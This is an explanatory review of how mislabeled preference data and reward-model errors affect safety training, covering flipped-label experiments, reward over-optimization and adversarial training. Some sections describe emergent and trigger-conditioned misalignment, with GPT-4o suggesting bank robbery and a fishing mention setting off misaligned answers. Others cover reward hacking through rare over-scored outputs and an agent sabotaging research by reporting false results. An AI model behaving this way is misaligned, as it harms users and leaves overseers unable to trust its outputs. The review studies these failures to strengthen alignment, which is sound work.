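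Harmful responses may become harder for labelers to catch as models improve. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training AI systems to win human approval concentrates their remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research and doesn't measure labeling errors, but its argument applies naturally to preference data. As models stop making obvious mistakes, a growing share of the harmful responses that labelers see will look fine.

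### Rare cases disappear from the averages

None of the evidence so far isolates rarity, and the usual agreement statistics are poor at detecting errors in rare cases. Suppose 1% of responses contain a subtle hazard, and two labelers each notice it half the time, independently and with no false alarms. They agree on 99.5% of all responses, because most contain no hazard, even though each labeler misses half of the hazards. Kappa is a better warning sign, at about 0.50, but it doesn't show which hazards each labeler misses. If both miss the same ones, they agree on every response.

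*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) cautions that some of its agreement scores may be high because the labels are rare, since annotators can easily agree that a label is absent. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) compared five labels for each segment of UK police incident logs. Overall stability mostly reflected the dominant label, "none". Segments with a majority label of "strong" had major conflicts relatively often, meaning labels at least two steps apart on a four-step scale. Here the serious cases were less stable than the harmless ones, as the tail view predicts. But these labels mark signs of vulnerability in police records, not preferences between model responses.

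Kumar and colleagues come closest to separating rarity from severity in preference training, although they measured model failures, not label errors. They sorted prompts into categories of harm and trained models with standard DPO on their filtered data. The harmful response rate on test prompts was 29.7% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts and 16.5% for the more common ones. The filtering had already removed most pairs whose labels conflicted with the safety policy, so this gap probably has more to do with scarce examples or harder prompts than with wrong labels.

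The rare categories also differed enormously from one another:

| Category of harm | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses after standard DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |

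The rarest category had no failures. Its harm is unmistakable, so models may need few examples to recognize it. Professional advice was almost as rare and had one of the highest failure rates, perhaps because a dangerous answer about medicine or law looks much like a helpful one. If labelers find the same categories difficult, their errors would be concentrated where the model has the fewest examples to learn from. That is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the original labels were wrong in each category.

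No study measures the error rate of preference labels by both rarity and stakes, and the small relabeling studies couldn't have done so. If a dangerous situation makes up one in a thousand pairs, a random sample of 160 has a 15% chance of containing an example. To distinguish reliably between a flip rate of 20% in common cases and 30% in that rare one, researchers would need about 290 pairs of each kind. They would have to sample about 290,000 pairs at random to find that many rare ones, so they would need to search for them deliberately and have people with the relevant expertise relabel them.

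## What experiments with deliberately flipped labels show

Researchers can deliberately add label errors instead of searching for labelers' mistakes. They reverse some of a dataset's labels, train a model on the result, and compare it with a model trained on the original data. Because they choose which labels to reverse, they can keep the number of reversals fixed and vary only which examples are affected.

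### The same number of flips on different pairs

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on safety data in *SAFER*. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then reversed up to 5% of the labels (about 5,100) and trained new models from the same starting point.

In some runs they reversed random pairs. In others they reversed the pairs on which the original reward model saw the widest gap between the two responses. In the rest they reversed the pairs that had taught the original model most about safety, judging by its internal activity. The table gives scores on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench, in percent:

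| Labels reversed | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 5%, at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5%, widest score gaps | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5%, strongest safety pairs | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| 0.5%, strongest safety pairs | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |

Random flips hardly affected safety, as the averaging view predicts. By the inverse-square rule, a dataset with 5% random flips is as useful as a clean one 81% its size. But flipping the same number of labels on the strongest safety pairs cut the smaller model's safety score by more than 20 points and left its chat score intact. Flipping even 0.5% of the labels this way, about 510 pairs, lowered the safety score by 9 points for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one.

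The most likely explanation is that these errors were concentrated in particular kinds of pairs. Pairs that train the same behavior tend to be similar, so reversing the strongest ones can flip more than half the labels for that kind of pair, even when only 0.5% of all labels are flipped. Random flips leave about 95% of the labels intact for every common kind of pair. This is an inference, because Shi and colleagues don't report flip rates for each kind. In their experiments, flipping the pairs with the widest score gaps lowered both scores and brought chat close to the 50% expected from guessing, which fits Oyen and colleagues' finding that errors on clear cases do the most damage.

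Shi and colleagues chose the flips to do damage, so their result is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Real labelers probably make few mistakes on the pairs that teach safety most strongly, since the harm in many of them is obvious. The effect also varied with the selection method. Across a dozen variants, reversing 5% of the labels lowered the smaller model's safety score by 12 to 29 points. When an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the pairs instead, reversing 5% left the safety score at 91.9 and cut the chat score to 76.8. An auditor who reads the pairs may therefore struggle to tell which labels affect the model most.

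The experiment also doesn't test rarity, because the training data was mainly about safety. The chat scores come closer to testing it, because few of the pairs would have taught the models much about ordinary conversation, which left fewer correct labels to offset the wrong ones. Random flips lowered the chat scores by 5.3 points in the smaller model and 4.5 in the larger one, while safety scores barely changed. Losing labels doesn't seem to have caused the drop, since removing 10% of the pairs at random left both chat scores at about 90.

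The tail view would predict this, but the evidence is only suggestive. The chat section has 358 questions, so the drops amount to 19 and 16 questions. Chance alone can shift the score noticeably. Reversing 0.5% of the labels at random raised the smaller model's chat score by 9 questions.

Shi and colleagues also used their ranking to clean the data by removing the pairs that scored lowest for safety. Removing 4% helped most, raising the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the larger one. They explain that heavier removal discards "informative yet rare boundary cases" that help the model generalize.

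Two pairs with negative safety scores illustrate the problem. In one, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without being caught, and the labeler chose the response that helped. In the other, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", and the labeler chose writing advice over a refusal. The first label is wrong by any safety standard and the second is right, but a cleaning rule based on this score would favor removing both pairs. Still, removing more than 4% of pairs reduced the benefit by only about a point, or roughly 7 of the safety section's 740 questions, and Shi and colleagues don't report which pairs were discarded at those higher levels.

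### A conflicting result on close pairs

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found almost the opposite pattern on HH-RLHF. Wu trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the pairs with the widest score gaps left the learned preferences largely intact, while reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed them.

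Wu also measured how often the smaller model's choice on a test pair differed from that of a model trained on the original labels. The choices differed on 20% of pairs after uniform flips, 23% after flips on the clearest pairs and 40% after flips on the closest ones. Flipping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, gave 44%.

Wu suggests that close pairs supply most of the learning signal, which is true when the labels are correct. But under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reversed label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient than any label on a close pair, so the loss alone doesn't explain Wu's result. The result also conflicts with Shi and colleagues' finding that reversing clear pairs did damage, and with Gao and colleagues' finding that noise concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than uniform noise. The experiments used different data, models and flip rates.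 Until someone tests both kinds of flip on the same datasets, it's unclear whether errors on clear pairs always do the most damage.

A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the damage from Wu's uniform flips. Reversing 10%, 20% and 30% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points. But the average gap between its scores for better and worse responses halved at a flip rate of about 16%. The larger model's gap halved at about 33%. As the labels became less informative, the smaller model's scores also followed response length more closely. A model with weak evidence about a kind of case may therefore rely on a surface cue instead of becoming neutral.

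Methods built for random label noise can also fail when errors follow a cue, such as response length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with flips that favor shorter responses. When at least 20% of labels were flipped to favor shorter responses, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Which skills random noise wears away

If random noise harms some skills more than others, safety doesn't seem to be the most fragile. *Beyond Binary Preferences* breaks its results down by category for two kinds of noise. Its seven-step preference ratings come from HelpSteer2, a general dataset of under 9,000 pairs. "Random" noise replaced a share of these ratings with arbitrary ones. "Shift" noise moved ratings up or down by one step. The RewardBench scores, in percent, were:

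| Training labels | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.1 | 72.8 | 89.7 | 80.4 |
| All shifted one step | 95.5 | 69.3 | 85.3 | 88.1 |
| 25% random | 93.0 | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| 50% random | 89.4 | 63.6 | 87.8 | 61.9 |
| 75% random | 87.2 | 54.8 | 74.3 | 72.4 |
| All random | 54.2 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 66.8 |

The paper calls the shifts systematic and credits its training method with tolerating them. A simpler explanation is that moving a rating by one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but can never reverse a preference. The shifts also went up and down equally often, so they reveal little about systematic error in the sense of labelers agreeing on the wrong response.

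The random replacements are a better test. Guessing would give about 50% in most categories, so a model's lead over 50% is a rough measure of what it has learned. With half the ratings random, the model kept 95% of its lead on safety but only 60% on Chat Hard, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. With three quarters random, it kept 61% on safety and 21% on Chat Hard. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the safety score fell less, from 87.3% to 81.5% with three quarters of the ratings random. The reasoning scores are too erratic to interpret, since the model did better with entirely random ratings than with half random.

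The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal than others, which fits the evidence that labelers tend to agree about obvious harms. It also counts against a simple version of the tail view, because HelpSteer2 wasn't collected to teach safety. The starting language model probably recognized many harmful requests already, so, as in weak-to-strong generalization, the ratings only had to teach it to give harmful responses low scores. The ratings were still necessary, since the model did no better than guessing on safety when all of them were random. This resilience should extend to a rare hazard only if the starting model already recognizes that hazard.

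Noise in answer keys also seems to do more damage on hard questions. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by rewarding it for matching reference answers. They started from a dataset whose answers earlier work had treated as all wrong, but found that at least 16% were correct. After removing these, they varied the share of wrong answers in training. When every answer was wrong, accuracy was 8.6 points lower than with clean data on MATH-500 (a standard problem set), 8.9 points lower on AMC (a school competition), and 11.4 points lower on AIME (a much harder competition). The model's solutions to AIME problems also shrank from an average of 1,343 tokens (word fragments) to 932.

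The comparison between benchmarks is weak. The two years of AIME used in the test contain only 60 questions, so the difference between drops of 11.4 and 8.9 points is one or two questions. Hard problems also aren't necessarily rare in the training data.

Wrong reference answers also differ from reversed preferences in what they reward. A reversed preference always rewards the worse response over the better one, whereas a wrong reference answer mostly removes the reward for correct solutions. It only occasionally rewards a mistake, because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers and a solution must match the one in the key. If the key wrongly gives 17, a correct solution earns nothing, and a wrong solution earns a reward only if it ends in 17.

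This may explain why models can still learn from answer keys with error rates that would ruin preference data. The same researchers checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn plain questions into database queries, and found human errors in 62% of them. Five large models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the uncorrected examples than when trained on corrected ones. That is a serious loss, but a preference dataset with 62% of its labels reversed would teach the opposite of the intended preference.

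### Consistent errors in one subject can spread

So far the damage has mostly stayed within the skills the wrong labels were about. But training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first found it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that wrong rewards can have this effect. They used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, OpenAI's reasoning model, with an automated grader that rewarded inaccurate responses in one area (code, health, law or car maintenance). They asked the model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to that area, and counted answers that showed malice toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Such answers became more common as training progressed.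 They also trained GPT-4o directly on examples of bad car-maintenance advice. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Wang and colleagues think this happens because a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones, and rewarding bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. To test this, they found a pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic character. Amplifying it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

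They also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying proportions of good and bad responses to measure how much wrong data it took to cause misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong for health advice, and at 75% for code. With only 5% bad examples, the model still passed every behavioral test, but the internal pattern was already noticeably more active. These figures come from training on example responses, so they don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning or preference labels.

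Later work suggests that the earlier tests used prompts that rarely reveal the misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. When the prompt also asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was 22.3%. Some misalignment appeared in this format even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

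In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, the model answered ordinary questions normally. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Diluting the bad examples therefore confined much of the damage to a narrow range of situations instead of removing it. Those situations could easily be rare in use and missing from standard tests, which supports one part of the tail view. However, the poison depended entirely on whether the dish contained fish, so the errors were systematic within that category. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test whether the same number of poisoned recipes, scattered at random, would also produce a hidden trigger.

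Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, found similar spreading in reward models, using preference labels. They took a leading open reward model, already trained on 26 million pairs, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice. In every pair, the label favored harmful advice over sound advice of similar length and tone. Before this training, the model never scored the harmful response higher in a test of eight subjects. After training on the medical pairs, it did so in 86% of cases outside medicine, and after training on the financial pairs, in 97% of cases outside finance.

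Someone testing the altered models on an ordinary benchmark would have seen little sign of a problem. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, the models lost only about 5 points overall and still outscored an unaltered competitor, though their scores on the safety section fell by 7 to 11 points.

Some of the fragility came from the narrow training. Puri and Prakash trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the label favored the more polite one. After training, that copy preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of test cases, and its average score gap between sound and harmful advice shrank from 37 points to 3. The harmful labels still account for most of the reversal.

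The spread was also weaker in other settings. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the altered reward models preferred the harmful response in 17% to 37% of cases. Puri and Prakash also trained two ordinary language models on the same pairs with DPO. One went from favoring the harmful response in 25% of test cases to about 70%, and the other went from 22.5% to about 30%. Puri and Prakash sampled 800 responses after DPO training, and none was misaligned.

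The model trained on these 1,000 wrong labels last, with no correct labels mixed in. If they had been scattered through the original 26 million pairs, correct labels on similar advice would have counteracted them. The experiment shows how far a consistent error can spread once a model has learned it, but not how many such wrong labels a normal dataset can contain before a model learns the error.

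### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how rare a subject was while holding everything else fixed. To do so, researchers could start with a large general dataset and add pairs on perhaps twenty narrow subjects, with labels checked by experts. For each subject, they would independently vary the number of pairs (for example 3, 30 or 300), the flip rate, and whether the flips were random or followed a rule, such as always favoring the more confident response.

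Half of the subjects should be dangerous and half harmless. A reward model's loss doesn't depend on how much harm an error would cause, so high stakes can affect learning only through other traits that tend to accompany them. For instance, dangerous requests may resemble innocent ones, or their harm may be hard to see. Matching each dangerous subject with a harmless one that is equally rare and equally hard to learn from clean labels would separate the effects of these traits from any effect of the danger itself.

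The three views predict different results. If random noise averages out, a 20% flip rate should do little damage to subjects with 30 or 300 preference pairs. If noise matters most for rare behaviors, the damage should be much greater for subjects with 3 pairs, especially where common cases point the model toward the wrong response. If systematic errors matter more than rarity, flips that follow a rule should do at least as much damage with 300 pairs as with 3, and the damage should spread to subjects whose own labels are all correct.

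Each subject would need far more test questions than current benchmarks provide, because distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 430 questions per condition. The researchers would also have to repeat every run with different flips, because a subject with three pairs and a 20% flip rate has no wrong labels about half the time. The expert labels would probably cost much more than the computing, since Shi and colleagues trained all the reward models for their own method in about 150 hours of processing on consumer graphics cards.

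## Whether rare reward errors stay rare in training and deployment

Training a language model on a reward model's scores changes how often the language model writes each response. A scoring error does almost no damage while the language model almost never writes the affected response, because total damage depends on how often the response appears as well as how harmful it is. But if the error gives the response a high score, training pushes the language model to write it more often.

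### How a one-in-10,000 response becomes the favorite

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous. The starting model refuses in 9,999 of 10,000 samples and complies in an odd format in the remaining one. The true value is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The reward model scores the refusals correctly but gives the odd answer a 2, perhaps because a labeler reversed the preference in the only training pair that contained a similar answer. The scoring error averages 0.0002 points over the starting model's responses.

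With score *r* and drift penalty β, ideal training multiplies a response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β). The odds of the odd answer become

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.9999}\times e^{(2-1)/\beta}$$

| Penalty (β) | Share of odd answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% |

The odd answer, which starts at one in 10,000, becomes more likely than the refusal once its lead in score, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of 9,999, about 9.2. For an answer that starts at one in a million, the threshold is about 13.8. Rarity therefore gives little protection, since an answer 100 times as rare needs a lead only 1.5 times as large.

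Developers can also skip this training and use best-of-N, which means sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The odd answer is selected 1% of the time with 100 samples and 63% of the time with 10,000.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three responses. The worst response appears only 2% of the time but gets the highest score, because the reward model partly rewards an irrelevant feature. The reward model still ranks the two common responses correctly, so it would look sound in a test on typical samples.

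### What a low average error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* and named it error-regret mismatch. It occurs when a reward model has low average error but the policy that maximizes its scores has high regret, meaning the policy's true value is far below that of the best available policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit *L*.

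Their first result is reassuring. If the data give some probability to every possible action in every situation, a small enough error guarantees low regret. Without a penalty for drifting, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of total reward}}{\text{range of reward per step}}\cdot \min D \cdot L$$

Here γ is the discount on future rewards and min *D* is the share of the data made up by the rarest combination of situation and action. Fluri and colleagues prove that the limit cannot be loosened by more than a factor of √2. The rarest case therefore determines how accurate the reward model has to be on average. In the example, the odd answer comes out ahead if the reward model over-scores it by a little more than 1 point. That answer makes up 0.0001 of the data, so only an average error below about 0.0001 rules this out.

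The second result assumes a fixed error level, which is closer to what developers face. If a bad policy's responses make up less than ε of the data, a reward model can give them all very high scores and still have an average error below ε. Lukas Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data might contain many harmful answers in ordinary English but almost none with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could give answers in that style high scores with little effect on its test error.

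Collecting a different dataset may not help. Suppose the tolerated error is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap. No matter how a developer divides the data among them, at least one style gets at most 1% of the data. Fluri and colleagues prove that in such cases no data distribution is safe. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point doesn't remove the problem, though the proof then applies only if the bad responses are even rarer.

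These results are worst-case because a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model meets the error limit, including one that ordinary training would almost never produce. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. Label noise matters here because it can make the bad reward model more likely. With clean labels, a reward model might still score the emoji style correctly by recognizing the harmful content. A wrong label on one of the few such examples is evidence against scoring it that way.

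### Rare errors that training doesn't find

Real training samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps rather than jumping straight to the ideal policy, so a response that never appears in the samples has little influence. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for a simplified model with a single prompt. Even when every possible response contributes to each update, each response's influence is proportional to its current probability. If the learned and true rewards differ only on sufficiently improbable responses, training on either one therefore gives nearly the same policy for a limited time.

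The time limit matters because the threshold for a sufficiently small probability shrinks exponentially as training continues. If there is no penalty and the two responses are treated as unrelated, Shang and colleagues' equations imply that the odd answer takes about 750 times as long to reach 50% when it starts at 0.01% as when it starts at 10%. Starting from 0.01%, it spends 90% of that time getting to 0.1%. A developer who sampled a few hundred responses late in training might therefore see nothing wrong, even though the answer's probability was about to rise quickly.

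A response whose reward is too high can also become more likely sooner if it resembles other responses that training is reinforcing. In Shang and colleagues' model, raising the probability of one response also raises the probability of responses with similar internal features. A harmful answer that resembles good answers to ordinary questions might therefore become more likely before training has sampled it often.

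Some scoring errors are harmless or even useful. An inaccurate score for a bad response rarely matters if the score is still low, since training steers the model away from that response anyway. Scoring a mediocre response too low can help, because otherwise the model may settle on it for a long time before finding a better one. Shang and colleagues used these distinctions to build accuracy measures that count harmful errors more heavily. These measures usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

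*Chasing the Tail* (2025) also found that it matters which responses the reward misranks. It compared a reward that reversed the order of the best responses with one that reversed the order of the worst. Errors among the best responses did little damage at first, but the win rate collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point. Ranking the good responses correctly was enough for training to work. However, the misranked bad responses still scored near the bottom, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a dangerous response gets a top score.

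### When a few scores are enormous

The size of the rare errors matters as well. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the learned reward as the true value plus an error and ask whether the usual penalty keeps training on course. That penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy *P* and the starting policy *Q*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

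Whether rare reward errors stay rare depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, it falls at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed one it falls more slowly, so very large errors are more likely. The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by at least about 10 points by producing hugely over-scored responses more often. The chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*² in the heavy-tailed case and *e*^(−*t*) in the light-tailed case.

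| Size of the errors | New frequency | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When reward errors have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average reward by writing, on rare occasions, responses that the reward model scores far too high. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can reach any average reward this way with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no more true value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Whether training would find such a policy depends on how the training is done.

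If the reward error has light tails and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets the true value rise without limit. The odd answer shows why independence matters. It scores only 1 point above the refusal, so no heavy tail is involved, but the error falls on the worst response. Capping the scores would rule out the catastrophic kind of failure but not this one. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate independence too.

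They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked light-tailed, but one of Starling's plots was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Producing its best result 1% of the time would have required 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

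Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. A sample of 16,000 also has only a 1.6% chance of including a given one-in-a-million response. None of these tests focused on dangerous requests.

Later work hasn't found clear evidence of heavy tails in ordinary reward models. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy tails themselves. They trained a small reward model on HH-RLHF, raised the absolute value of its scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the transformed scores. A stronger reward model then scored the language model's responses. Under a KL penalty, these scores first rose and then collapsed, while the training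 reward generally kept rising.

Raising scores to a power in this way doesn't change their order, so the altered reward model would get the same accuracy on any test where it picks the better of two responses. Such a test can't show whether a reward model has the kind of extreme scores that made training fail.

Zhang and colleagues got steadier results with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes making an improbable response much more likely more heavily than KL divergence does. In the example of the odd answer, raising its frequency from 0.01% to 1% gives a penalty of 0.036 under KL divergence and 0.68 under Rényi divergence of order 2. But raising it to 100% gives a penalty of 9.2 under both, so the Rényi penalty discourages the early increases more strongly but doesn't rule out the model always giving that answer.

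Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This shows that one overall curve can hide large differences between prompts. It isn't evidence of rare, enormous errors, because they scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and, unlike Kwa and colleagues, call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. In their experiments on mathematics and other questions, choosing the top-scoring response typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it as the number of responses rose to as many as 1,024, so over-optimization doesn't seem to require heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' sense.

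### When retraining can absorb the errors

If training turns a rare error into a common one, the error becomes easier to notice. Once the odd answer makes up 69% of responses, newly labeled data will soon include hundreds of examples of it. Random mistakes in those labels will mostly average out, so the next round of training can correct the problem. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the model does before then.

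Paul Christiano made this idea precise in 2021 by defining a low-stakes setting as one where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate his definition with three quantities. Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, *k* the number of decisions before the model can learn from new data, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system is on the order of

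$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose one decision can lose at most 1 unit of value and retraining lags by 10 decisions. Ignoring constants, the bound is 10,000 units over a million decisions, or 0.01 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is 100,000 units, or 0.001 per decision. The average loss shrinks because the model keeps training on the situations that arise. When the situations change, it may do badly until it adapts. The proof of this square-root growth doesn't cover neural networks, so for language models the formula is only a reasonable expectation.

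If a single decision can lose a million units, the bound for the first million decisions becomes 10 billion units, which is too large to be useful. Retraining after the first failure may come too late. A case that arises once in 10,000 decisions will come up about 100 times in a million. That is plenty to learn from if each failure is an awkward reply, but far too many if each one helps someone make a weapon.

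The argument also assumes a good objective, so it gives no reason to tolerate systematic label errors, which each round of retraining reinforces. Buhl and colleagues' version of the bound includes such errors:

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

Here ε′ is the share of cases that the system still gets wrong after successful training. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With ρ = 1, *k* = 10 and ε′ = 0.1%, the two terms are equal at 100 million decisions, and beyond that the persistent errors account for most of the bound. Small mistakes in the same direction can add up to serious harm even when no single decision matters much.

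### A safety case that depends on low stakes

Buhl and colleagues use these ideas in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They imagine an AI agent that does AI research in a data center with no outside connection. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and hands over a paper. The developers then reset the data center. To train the agent, developers have two AI systems debate an answer and reward them according to a real or simulated human judgment. The main danger is that the agent sabotages research, for instance by reporting false results.

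The argument needs four claims:

- Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
- A system playing those strategies gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
- At that error rate, the system can't do unacceptable harm.

Labeling errors matter most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes by human judges to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones, such as those caused by shared biases. They expect getting good human judgments to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

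In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, because a few errors are enough to cause unacceptable harm. The third also fails, because developers can't wait for a disaster and then train on it. The risk depends heavily on how many errors a disaster requires. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions and gets 0.1% of them wrong, independently. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, about 1 run in 20,000 will contain enough of them. If it takes only one, 86% of runs will. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a bias shared by the human judges could let through a series of related errors.

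Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could extend the argument by applying the debate to many proposed actions before the agent carries any of them out. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when an error would be more severe, which would leave only inconsequential errors. The labeling studies give this idea mixed support, since people easily recognize blatant harms but can miss serious ones in technical or confident language. Buhl and colleagues don't consider the overall argument strong with the techniques available when they wrote it.

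### An early attempt to make failures extremely rare

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to push a failure rate far below what ordinary training achieves. They had a language model continue short passages of fan fiction and, as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, counted any continuation that introduced an injury to a character as a failure. A second, smaller model scored each continuation for injury and blocked those that scored too high.

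About 2.4% of unfiltered continuations contained an injury. With the filter, the estimated rate was between 2 and 5 in 100,000. To achieve this, the researchers used more than 166,000 labeled training examples, many of which they had selected because they were likely to contain injuries. In training, they repeated examples with injuries up to five times and treated "Unsure" labels as injuries. They also set a very strict cutoff, blocking any continuation that scored above about 0.2%.

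The cutoff blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. This mattered little because the system could generate another one, and human raters judged the filtered text about as good as the unfiltered text. Refusing a quarter of harmless questions would be a much bigger problem for a chatbot.

Ziegler and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool the model and developers then train the model on those inputs. Contractors rewrote passages until the filter missed an injury. They later used a tool that suggested words likely to lower the filter's score. After the filter was trained on such examples, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes to fool it, up from 13. The failure rate on ordinary passages didn't measurably change, but each version of the filter missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test set, too few to tell the versions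 apart.

Labeling mistakes affected the measurement more than the training. The filter worked well even though 89% of its training examples had only one labeler each. This may be because labelers rarely made mistakes on plainly harmless text. If they had flipped even 0.5% of labels uniformly at random, a well-calibrated filter would never give a score below 0.5%, so the strict cutoff of 0.2% would have blocked everything. Most harmless continuations passed, which suggests that the errors were concentrated in doubtful cases.

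For the test set, two people labeled every example and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary examples, or 391 in total, while the filter failed on only two or three. If the final labels had marked 0.01% of harmless examples as injuries, they would have added about seven false failures. An injury that everyone missed would have counted as a success. The researchers listed four test examples that at least one version of the filter missed, and they judged only one of them clearly injurious.

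Labelers disagreed much more often on the adversarial examples (10.2%). Because of a misunderstanding with the labeling company, the test labels also had no "Unsure" option, so many borderline rewrites counted as injuries. The labels were therefore least certain on the examples meant to expose the filter's worst failures.

Redwood Research, the organization behind the project, later said its original announcement was too positive. Adversarial training had not lowered the random failure rate or removed the most blatant failures. A researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The contractors had mostly produced borderline cases because they were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text.

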